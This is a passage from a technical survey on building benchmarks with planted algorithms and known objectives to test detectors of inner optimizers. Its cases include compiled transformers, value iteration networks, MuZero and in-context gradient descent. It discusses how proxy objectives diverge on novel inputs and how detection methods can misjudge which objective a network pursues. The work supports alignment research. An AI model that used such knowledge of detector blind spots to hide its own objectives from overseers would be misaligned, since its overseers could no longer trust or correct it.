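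In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) also point out that the original strict term swaps only one unassigned component at a time. Two unassigned heads could each carry a copy of the answer, and a later layer could discard whichever copy differs from the rest, so neither head would appear to matter when swapped alone. They instead include each unassigned component in the swap with probability one half, so that training often disturbs several together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 networks they added later.

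Anders also reviewed the 17 networks of the first release and judged that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their answers. He considered five the most robust, including the x-counting network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same method to 30 further programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable networks. Researchers who plant algorithms this way therefore need to check each network and can expect to discard many.

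### Several algorithms in one network

Each InterpBench network performs a single task, whereas trained networks reuse their parts. This matters for planners because, as the first section noted, an optimizer in an ordinary network may not occupy a separate module. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which several known circuits pass through the same MLP. They built the circuits from four tasks:

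- deciding whether brackets are balanced
- deciding whether a string has more left brackets than right ones
- removing consecutive repeats of a letter
- removing every letter that has appeared before

A token at the start of the input identifies the task, and one attention head reads it. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. Swaps between tasks could give a run on brackets a letter that the bracket program has no rule for, so any such token was replaced with a random valid one.

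They hoped that sharing would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in trained networks, but they did not have time to check. They also wanted to test sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anders foresaw that if the tool failed to find the planted variables, it would be unclear whether the tool was bad or the training had not planted the variables properly. The same ambiguity would arise if a detector found no planner in a semi-synthetic network.

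Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, plant algorithms in a language model that already exists. They took GPT-2-large and gave it three compiled programs, one per copy. The programs count the x's in a string, add two integers, and check whether each kind of bracket balances regardless of how the kinds interleave. Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first measures errors on the task. The second measures how far the model's text predictions drift from those of the original model, so that it keeps its general abilities. The third aligns the model's activations with those of the compiled network:

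$$L_{\text{ALG}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{i}_{\text{mapped}},\,h^{i}_{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big)$$

Here k is the number of layers in the compiled network, and h is the residual stream after layer i. "Mapped" means that a learned linear map has reduced the model's residual stream to the size of the compiled one. The cosine is 1 when the two streams point in the same direction. Training also replaces everything outside this planted subspace at the last aligned layer with activations from another example, to make the model rely on the subspace.

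The models reached 95% to 99.9% accuracy on the three tasks, and their predictions on unrelated text barely changed. Vergara-Browne and Soto could read the program's variables out of the activations. Adding noise to the planted subspace hurt performance much more than adding it in random directions, which is evidence that the models use the variables.

The model with the planted program had mixed results on unfamiliar inputs. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, it was 98.5% accurate, against 88.6% for a comparison model trained with only the first two losses. On longer strings in the counting task, the two models were 2.8% and 3.5% accurate. The compiled programs themselves can't handle some of these tests. Even so, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model seems to stop representing the program's variables when inputs differ radically from those in training.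 This would be a serious weakness for a planted goal, because an inner objective and its proxy diverge on exactly such inputs, and the planted goal could stop being a reliable ground truth there.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

When a network's circuit is known, an experimenter can check which connections a method identified correctly. The circuits of ordinary language models are not known in this way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers both cases, therefore reports AUROC only for a network trained for the benchmark in the style of InterpBench. For four ordinary language models it uses faithfulness, which measures how well the model's original behaviour is preserved when an experimenter replaces the activity outside the proposed circuit.

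Known circuits let researchers test whether faithfulness scores are reliable. Geng, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models. They made rival circuits of equal size by swapping some of the reference circuit's components or connections for others. They then tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new inputs when they replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from other inputs.

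When the faithfulness score used activity from other inputs, it was higher for the worse of two altered circuits in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Using zeros instead made the score far less reliable. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, it ranked the circuits wrongly in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the lower-scoring one.

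Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the replaced activity, which changes the inputs to the remaining components. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original activity outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction held on new inputs. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that activity outside the circuits can change the ranking, but not how to choose in advance which activity to restore.

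Someone who chose circuits only by the behavioural test used as the standard here would usually have passed over the planted one. EAP with integrated gradients found circuits of the same size as the known ones. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, these circuits matched the model's answers slightly more often on average than the known circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. A test of whether a method can locate a planner should therefore compare the circuit it finds with the list of planted components, and count behaviour as separate evidence.

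Even that comparison requires decisions. The discovery methods in InterpBench can select parts of an attention head, but the training constrained only whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues count the whole head as found when a method selects any part of it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that such choices can greatly affect the result. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a normal network with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two networks seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, in some cases close to chance. Nobody can say which comparison is right,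 because the networks' mechanisms are unknown even though the proof rules are known. A benchmark for planners would need to fix the unit of comparison and the rule for ties before anyone runs a detector.

A different approach tests whether two networks share the same algorithm without describing the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a score for this called congruity. The procedure creates variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. It then checks, over many rounds, whether one network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks use the same algorithm, both outcomes should be equally likely, and congruity is close to 1. If a network always resembles its own variant more, congruity is 0.

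The test task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four hand-written programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The technique of Gupta and colleagues supplied 100 trained variants of each program. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score reflected how similar two programs were as well as whether they were the same.

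An experimenter could use congruity to test whether an unknown corridor network is more like a planted planner or a planted lookup table. Making variants of the unknown network would still require knowing which of its components are irrelevant, which is a circuit discovery problem. The score would also not reveal a difference in target if the experimenter measured it only in the training corridor, because the compiled door planner and coin planner have identical activations there.

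### The missing planner

None of these suites appears to contain a planner with a target. The InterpBench programs count tokens, flag spam by keyword, test for primes and transform lists in simple ways. The shared-MLP networks handle brackets and repeated letters, and Tracr-Injection adds counting and arithmetic. Sheng and Fu's proof task comes closest to requiring a choice, because the network must sometimes select which side of an "or" to prove. But they trained the network on the correct next step and did not plant a search or an objective.

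The corridor planner seems small enough for strict interchange training, with one layer for each sweep of value iteration. If the door and the coin always share a cell in the training inputs, the door program and the coin program predict the same result for every possible swap. A network with either target, or a mixture of the two, would then satisfy all three loss terms. To plant the door as the target, the experimenter has to include corridors where the door and the coin are in different cells.

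The lookup-table control should go through the same training as the planner, in a transformer of the same size. Otherwise a detector could tell the two apart by superficial differences in their weights.

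## Networks built with an explicit planner and a learned reward

An experimenter can also build a planning procedure into a network's architecture and let training fill in the rest. One module compares the options, so the experimenter knows where optimization happens, which is harder to establish in most trained networks. Another part, labelled "reward", is meant to hold the planner's target, and it gets its contents from training on a task instead of from a hand-written program. The network's weights are therefore more natural than compiled ones. But the label only reflects the designer's intent, and training may put something else there.

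### Value iteration as a network layer

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that a sweep of value iteration, the method behind the compiled corridor planner, has the same form as a layer of a convolutional network. A convolution applies one small set of weights at every cell of a grid, and computes each cell's output from that cell and its neighbours. A value iteration network (VIN) works as follows:

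1. An ordinary convolutional network, f_R, turns the input, such as a picture of a maze, into a reward map with one number per cell.
2. A convolution combines the rewards and current values around each cell into an action value for each action.
3. The maximum over the actions becomes the cell's new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 K times with the same weights. A final layer then turns the action values at the agent's cell into a probability for each move.

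Steps 2 and 3 can be written as

$$Q_a(i)=\sum_{\delta}\big[W^R_{a,\delta}\,R(i+\delta)+W^V_{a,\delta}\,V_k(i+\delta)\big],\qquad V_{k+1}(i)=\max_a Q_a(i)$$

Here i is a cell, δ runs over the offsets to nearby cells, R is the reward map, V_k is the value after k sweeps, and W^R and W^V are learned weights for action a.

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on demonstrations of shortest paths, without providing a target reward map. They adjusted f_R by backpropagating errors in the network's predicted moves through all K sweeps. On grids with scattered obstacles, the learned map was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

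On new 28 × 28 grids, the VIN reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two convolutional networks without a planning module. On 8 × 8 grids, the gap was only about two percentage points. The networks had similar errors on individual moves on the large grids (0.11 for the VIN, 0.13 and 0.09 for the others), so a detector that scored single moves could not have identified the network with the planner.

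### Moving the reward in the corridor

For the corridor, a VIN needs two actions, left and right. If f_R marks the door, the reward map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). With suitable weights, the VIN's sweeps give the same values as the compiled planner, and the agent in cell 3 steps right.

This requires the experimenter to hold the values of the end cells at 0, because the convolution treats all cells alike and has no representation of the end of an episode. If those values were not held at 0, the third sweep would give cell 4 a value of 1.81, as if the agent could step out of the door and collect the reward again.

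The experimenter can now overwrite the map with (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) without changing the input or the weights. In cell 3, the action value for stepping left rises from 0.729 to 0.9, and the value for stepping right falls from 0.9 to 0.729. The agent should turn around and walk away from the door. In the training corridor, it should walk to an empty cell.

This edit tests whether the network uses the recovered objective to choose its actions. The finding "the network pursues whatever this map marks" implies both that the map contains certain numbers and that the network chooses by them. Reading the map supports only the first claim. If the agent still steps right once the map has been edited, the second claim is wrong, at least for that corridor.

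Graded edits are a more demanding test. With a reward of 1 in cell 1 and 0.85 in cell 5, a planner with a discount of 0.9 should step left from cell 3 (a discounted reward of 0.9 against 0.765) but right from cell 4 (0.85 against 0.81). A network that only moves toward the largest number on the map would step left from both cells.

In the training corridor, f_R produces the same map whether it responds to the door or to the coin, so editing that map does not show which one is the target. The experimenter also has to run f_R on a corridor where the door and the coin are in different places. The inner objective is therefore better identified with f_R, the rule that produces the maps, than with any single map.

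An edit to the reward can also fail because the network bypasses its planner. In the general design of Tamar and colleagues, the final layer may see the original input as well as the planner's output. One of their tasks was to follow links on a children's version of Wikipedia to a page described by a short query. The VIN planned over a small graph of the top categories. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a network without the planner on 1,025, so an edit to the reward might have had little effect there even if the planner worked perfectly. The planner helped more from random starting pages, where the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the network without the planner on 304.

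### When a reward map does more than hold a goal

The readable reward maps came from fairly open grids. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes, where routes wind much more. In 24.6% of states, it scored at least one move into a wall at least as high as some legal move. The agent often got stuck at a false peak in the values, and some of the higher values appeared inside walls.

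They trace the problem to the architecture. A VIN applies the same transition weights everywhere, so they cannot represent a wall that blocks one particular move. The network can discourage the move only by giving the wall a low reward. The reward map therefore encodes both what the agent should seek and where it can go, and a detector that read the map literally would report an aversion to walls as part of the objective. The two sets of weights, W^R and W^V, can also imply different movements for rewards and values. Nor do the internal actions match real moves one to one, since Ishida and Henriques gave their VIN 40 internal actions, far more than the number of real moves.

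Their alternative, CALVIN, has a separate part that predicts which moves are available. It failed the same check in only 1.6% of states. This result depended on both the architecture and training the parts directly on information from the demonstrations. In mazes that the agent could see only gradually, CALVIN reached the target 92.2% of the time, but only 8.3% of the time without the extra loss on its transition part. An experimenter who wants a module to match its label should probably also train the module on that label.

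It is also unclear how much the built-in planner helps. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) replaced the maximum over actions with an LSTM, a recurrent unit that learns what to keep from one step to the next. On 15 × 15 mazes with four compass moves, the best LSTM version found shortest paths from 99.2% of states, and the best VIN from 93.9%. With only 10,000 training mazes, the gap widened to 97.8% against 90.3%, even though a useful built-in planner should help most when data are scarce. The VIN's results varied with its random starting weights, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its training problems may have hidden a benefit from the planner.

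VINs did unusually well when the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction. Lee and colleagues examined the weights and reward vectors but could not find out why. So a trained VIN's behaviour can be hard to explain even when its reward module is labelled. The LSTM version is even harder to use as ground truth, because it solves the mazes better and one cannot tell from its architecture whether it plans.

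### MuZero's parts and its search

VINs plan over a grid whose layout the designer supplies. MuZero learns its own model of what actions do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, showed that it could match its predecessor AlphaZero at board games without receiving the rules. It has three learned functions:

- The **representation** function turns observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers.
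- The **dynamics** function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The **prediction** function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a probability for each action before any search.

Training runs the model for five imagined steps along recorded play. It compares the model's predicted rewards with the observed ones, its values with later results, and its priors with the search's choices. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board or a screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model value-equivalent because it should preserve the quantities needed for control and may discard everything else.

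MuZero's tree search builds on these predictions with a relative of the UCT rule described earlier. Each simulation starts at the current hidden state and repeatedly takes the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average return found so far, P is the policy prior, N counts visits, and c is about 1.25 for small searches. When the simulation reaches an action it has not tried, the dynamics function supplies a new state and the prediction function evaluates it. The search then updates the averages along the path with the return

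$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{l-1}r_l+\gamma^l v_l$$

Here r₁ to r_l are the predicted rewards on the path, v_l is the predicted value at its end, and γ is the discount. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks each move with probability proportional to the number of visits that move received.

MuZero is an imperfect stand-in for an inner optimizer because its tree search is hand-written code that calls the network, so a detector that receives only the weights cannot find the search. A VIN, by contrast, has its whole planner inside the network. MuZero is more useful for studying agents whose objective is divided among several learned parts that can conflict.

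### Which part holds the objective

In the corridor, the reward head (the output that predicts rewards) might respond to the door while the value head responds to the coin. Both would fit the training data perfectly, because the door and the coin are always in the same cell during training. The policy prior might simply favour stepping right.

At test, with the coin in cell 1, the agent's behaviour depends on how far it searches. Without search, it follows the prior and steps right. If it looks one step ahead from cell 3, neither step earns a reward, so the choice depends on the value head. Stepping left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stepping right is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes toward the coin. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds the predicted reward for entering the door, which is worth 0.9. The best plan that starts to the left is to turn back to cell 3, which is worth only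 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the agent goes toward the door, even though its weights are the same.

Real systems show disagreements of this kind. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero on solved games, where the correct value of every position is known. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play optimally with search, yet its value head sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position while its policy chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. AlphaZero's training loss has separate terms for policy and value, but none for their agreement. When Grupen and colleagues changed training so that the agent sometimes had to act on its value predictions, and added mirrored and rotated positions, the disagreement fell by up to 76%.

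Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries actions in order without using the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent did substantially worse with this search than by following the prior alone. They suspect that the value head makes large errors on moves that have low prior probability, which the usual search seldom visits.

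The reward head seems the most natural place to look for the objective, because the value head and the prior are meant to follow from it. But in Go the only reward comes at the end of the game, so a search that stops earlier relies on the value head to compare positions. A benchmark should therefore record the search depth and each part's target. A detector that reports "coin" for the corridor agent would be right about the value head and about one-step search, but wrong about the reward head.

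### A learned model that works only near familiar play

The dynamics function's label is also only roughly accurate. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They ran action sequences through the learned model and the true environment, then compared the total rewards. Errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

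He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support planning on its own. They removed the policy prior's influence and replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely with the learned model. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true environment. Restoring the prior helped, apparently because it kept the search to actions for which the model was accurate.

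This complicates reward editing in MuZero. If an experimenter changed the reward head to favour something the agent had always avoided, the search would have to evaluate unfamiliar actions, for which the model is least reliable. The policy prior would also steer the search back towards the old behaviour. An agent that failed to pursue the new target might therefore still be planning, but with a poor model of how to reach it.

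In a later study, *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns its hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few simulated steps but blurry after 20. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or vanished. Guei and colleagues found that search could compensate for many of these errors, although very large searches made play worse. The decoder had no large overall effect on playing strength, so it may be a practical way for an experimenter to see which future states the planner predicts.

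### How much the planner contributes

Hamrick and colleagues also measured what search adds to MuZero by switching search off in different places. They tested eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robot control. In variants that learned without full search, a one-step look-ahead supplied the training targets. The scores below are medians, on a scale where 0 is a randomly initialised policy and 100 is full MuZero.

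| Where the agent uses full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions at test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. In a separate comparison, trained agents scored only 7.4 percentage points higher with search at test time than without it. The only large gains were in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary in training too, and a depth of two was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

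Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar contrast. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the prior. The researchers suggest that training had built the benefits of search into the prior.

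These results suggest that ablation can miss planning. If disabling the search in a trained agent barely changed its score, a detector based on that test would classify the agent as not planning, even though the program ran a search before every move. The answer key therefore needs to record both whether a search takes place and how much the agent's choices depend on it in that task.

### A frozen reward or a learned one

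An experimenter can set the reward module by hand and freeze it, so training changes only the other parts. Researchers already fix parts of planners for practical reasons. In the Wikipedia task, Tamar and colleagues took the VIN's transitions from the known links between categories. Ishida and Henriques note that most earlier work on VINs in robots supplied maps of the obstacles and the goal.

Freezing the reward does not guarantee that the network will pursue the objective that the reward encodes. Suppose the frozen module marks the door with a 1, but the demonstrations show an agent walking to a coin at the opposite end. The final layer can learn to pick the move with the lowest action value. It would then choose left (0.729) over right (0.9) from cell 3, and would also step left from cells 2 and 4. The network would avoid the door every time, even though its door objective would be intact.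 Moving the 1 to cell 1 would reveal this, because the agent would then step right, away from the marked cell.

| Design | What the experimenter knows before training | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, transitions and choice rule all frozen | The target, and how each choice follows from it | Whether the implementation works as intended |
| Only the reward frozen | Which feature of the input the reward module marks | Whether the learned parts seek that feature, avoid it or ignore it |
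| Everything learned end to end | Where the designer intended a target to be | What the reward module responds to, and whether it drives the choice |

When every part is frozen, the planner's objective is known about as surely as the compiled planner's, and the network is about as artificial. It suits tests of whether a detector can recover an objective at all, because any wrong answer must be the detector's error.

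With end-to-end learning, the experimenter loses that certainty, but training selects the target. An experimenter could train many VINs on corridors where the door and the coin share a cell, then run each reward module on corridors where they are in different cells. Some modules might mark the door, some might mark the coin, and some might partly mark both. Editing each network's map would then show whether the agent acts on what its module marks. Only the networks that pass this test belong in a benchmark as planners with a known target, and the experimenter should select them before running any detector.

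## Transformers that solve a regression problem with a known objective

Unlike a value iteration network, an ordinary transformer has no built-in planning module, but on some tasks researchers can work out what a good internal optimizer would compute and then check whether training produced it. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) took this approach with transformers trained to continue sequences of numbers. They argue that the networks learned to fit a small linear model to each sequence while reading it. If so, the inner objective is the linear model's error on the sequence so far, which is easy to write down. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

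### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input followed by its target, and the network has to predict the target for the input 3. A linear model with a single weight w predicts wx for the input x. Its squared error on the context is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w-2)^2+\tfrac12(2w-4)^2$$

The error is lowest at w = 2, which gives the prediction 6 for the input 3. Gradient descent approaches this minimum by repeatedly moving w against the slope of the error, 5w − 10. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the first slope is −10 and the weight becomes 1.0. The next slope is −5 and the weight becomes 1.5. The prediction goes from 0 to 3.0 and then to 4.5.

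A linear self-attention layer can carry out one such step. In attention, the position that gathers information has a query, and each position it reads from has a key and a value. A linear layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. (Standard attention first applies a softmax, which turns these products into shares that sum to 1.) Let the query be the new input x, let each key be an example's input x_i, and let each value be the step size η times the example's error under the starting weight w₀. The layer then adds

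$$\sum_i \eta\,(y_i-w_0x_i)\,x_i\,x=-\eta\,L'(w_0)\,x$$

to the starting prediction w₀x, where L′ is the slope. The sum is (w₀ − ηL′(w₀))x, which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent. In the example, the first pair contributes 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 and the second contributes 0.1 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4, for a total of 3.0. The layer never has to store the weight 1.0 anywhere, because it computes only the prediction that follows from it.

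Predicting a sequence is the same problem. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains both examples, since each element is the target for the one before. For sequences of vectors s₁, s₂ and so on, a matrix Φ takes the place of w, and the inner objective at time t is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights that make one linear layer take a gradient step on this loss at every position at once. Each position must already hold its own element and the previous one, which an earlier layer has to copy there.

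Two such layers stacked together differ from two ordinary gradient steps when the network reads a sequence in order, because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The first example therefore cannot use the second, and its prediction after one layer is 0.2 instead of the 1.0 that a weight of 1.0 would give. The second layer uses this out-of-date error and moves the prediction for the input 3 to 4.74 instead of 4.5. Although 4.74 is closer to 6, von Oswald and colleagues expect the stacked version to be slower than true gradient descent in general. For deep networks they propose another procedure, in which successive layers gradually rescale the inputs so that a single gradient step at the end lands near the minimum.

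### Different algorithms with the same answer

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of p, its solution for a single weight is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+p}$$

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a penalty of 5, this is 10/(5 + 5) = 1.0, the same weight as after one gradient step. A network that predicts 3.0 may therefore have taken one step towards the minimum of the squared error, or it may have fully minimised a different objective that favours small weights. It may also have averaged the two targets, which also gives 3, without fitting a model.

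The candidates give different weights in a second context, where the example (1, 2) appears twice. One gradient step gives a weight of 0.4, and ridge regression gives 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Algorithm | Prediction for 3 after (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Prediction for 3 after (1, 2) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, step size 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 5 | 3.0 | 1.71 |
| Average of the targets | 3.0 | 2.0 |

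Adding more contexts would not necessarily have helped. The gradient step multiplies Σxy by 0.1, while ridge regression divides it by Σx² + 5, so the two agree on every context whose squared inputs sum to 5. Testing thousands of these contexts would not show which objective the network minimises, just as repeated runs in the training corridor cannot distinguish the door planner from the coin planner.

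With a starting weight of 0, one gradient step multiplies each input by its target, adds up the products and scales the result. A Hebbian rule, an old model of how a memory might associate pairs of signals, does the same arithmetic, so no context can distinguish the two. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention works as a Hebbian rule. Calling a single layer an optimizer is therefore partly a choice of words. The claim is more substantive for a deep network, where one can check whether successive layers reduce the error.

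### What the trained networks compute

Von Oswald and colleagues generated each training sequence with a new random rule, so a network could not do well by memorising one rule. In the simplest task, the rule was a random rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, with some noise added. In harder versions, the network saw only part of the underlying state, or the rule was nonlinear. The base objective was the squared error of the next-element predictions, averaged over all sequences.

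The evidence is strongest for a network with one linear attention layer, which received the current and previous elements together. After training, its weights had the same pattern as the hand-constructed weights, and its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. When the researchers also fitted the starting weights, the construction reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

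A six-layer linear network was harder to interpret. Its trained weights were regular enough that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200. To check this compression, the researchers averaged the trained and compressed weights, and a network using the average lost almost no accuracy. Yet they found the compressed formula convoluted and could not match it exactly to their proposed optimizer, so they had a short, accurate description of the weights but still did not know which algorithm the network was running.

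They therefore trained probes on each layer to predict the next element and the rescaled input that their procedure for deep networks should produce. The probes predicted both more accurately in later layers and with longer contexts, including in standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. The next-element result is weak evidence, since any network that builds up its prediction over several layers might show the same trend. The rescaled input is more specific to the proposed algorithm, although its presence does not prove that the network uses it.

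As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as they did for the constructed algorithm run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings to make it accurate, not to make it imitate the transformers, so flexible fitting is unlikely to explain the match.

The main rival explanation is the induction head, which finds earlier elements similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the input 3, a strict version would pick the second example and predict 4. Softer versions take a weighted average of the two targets, so they cannot predict more than 4. This mechanism depends on the softmax to single out the best match. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them, the networks worked almost as well for inputs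 with enough dimensions, except when the replaced layer was the first. This is consistent with an algorithm that first copies each element to the next position, which needs sharp attention, and then fits a linear model.

In the most informative test, the researchers gave the trained networks inputs unlike those in training, namely ordinary regression problems written as an alternating list of inputs and targets. The copying layer pairs each element with the next, so it also pairs each target with the input that follows it. Given the running example as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the network gets the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also the meaningless pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). Least squares on all four gives a weight of 26/25 = 1.04 and a prediction of about 3.1, when the correct answer is 6.

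The transformers improved with more examples but remained worse than proper regression. A least-squares model fitted to the same neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise at the start. Adding a specially trained separator token after each example improved the transformers' predictions considerably. The inner objective therefore seems to be the error on all neighbouring pairs, a small but unusually well-understood proxy goal that suits the training sequences but not regression problems.

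### A layer that minimises the error by design

Von Oswald and colleagues also built a mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves the ridge regression problem exactly at every position. It treats keys as inputs and values as targets, finds the matrix

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert\Phi\rVert^2}{2\lambda}$$

and applies it to the query. Here k and v are the keys and values, and 1/λ is the penalty. The layer avoids solving the problem from scratch each time by keeping a running inverse. In the one-weight example with a penalty of 5, the inverse starts at 1/5, becomes 1/6 after the input 1 and 1/10 after the input 2. Multiplying 1/10 by Σxy = 10 gives the weight 1.0. The memory this requires does not grow with the sequence, but the layer has to process positions one after another, which slows training.

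A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer was the most accurate model tested, and standard transformers approached its error as they became deeper. The researchers regard this as further support for their account. The support is fairly indirect, because the mesa-layer solves least-squares problems exactly and should do well on these tasks whatever algorithm the standard transformers use.

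Like the value iteration network, the mesa-layer gives the experimenter ground truth about where the optimization happens and what form the objective takes, but training determines the keys, the values and the strength of the penalty. In the sequence tasks, one can check that the layer predicts each element from the one before, but there is no similarly simple check for text. *MesaNet* (2025) continues this line of work under the name "locally optimal test-time training" and compares Mesa models with transformers and with recurrent designs such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet. An investigator could know exactly which error a layer in such a model minimises without knowing what the layer's inputs and targets represent.

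### When training finds the optimizer

The experiments show that training can produce in-context gradient descent, but not when it will. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed this question mathematically for a single linear attention layer. Within each sequence, every step multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed number of absolute value 1, without noise. They prove that training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent on the squared error if the distribution of the sequence's first element meets a certain condition. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy this condition, including normally distributed ones.

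The proof assumes that the layer's initial weights are nonzero only where the construction needs them. The condition on the first element ensures that training preserves this pattern while adjusting the sizes of the nonzero weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training finds the optimizer from an arbitrary start, although simulations with ordinary random weights supported the result. Zheng and colleagues prove that when the condition fails and the weights have no imposed structure, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

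They also show that the resulting optimizer can be a poor predictor. It recovers the sequence's true rule only under a stricter condition, which is not met when the first element is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Poor predictions therefore do not prove that a network lacks an inner optimizer. Similarly, one gradient step in the running example moves the weight only halfway to the correct value.

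Deeper networks might use a faster algorithm. Zheng and colleagues cite work suggesting that multi-layer attention models trained directly on regression examples use methods such as Newton's, but they consider it unclear whether models trained on sequences do the same. One form of Newton's method estimates the inverse of Σx², here 1/5, by repeatedly replacing an estimate m with m(2 − 5m). Multiplying each estimate by Σxy = 10 gives a weight.

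| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Newton's method, starting from m = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

An investigator who read the implied weight after each of two layers could not tell these methods apart on this context. Both methods minimise the squared error, so a detector could identify the objective correctly and still be wrong about the algorithm. A benchmark should score the objective and the algorithm separately.

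### The objection that regression is not agentic

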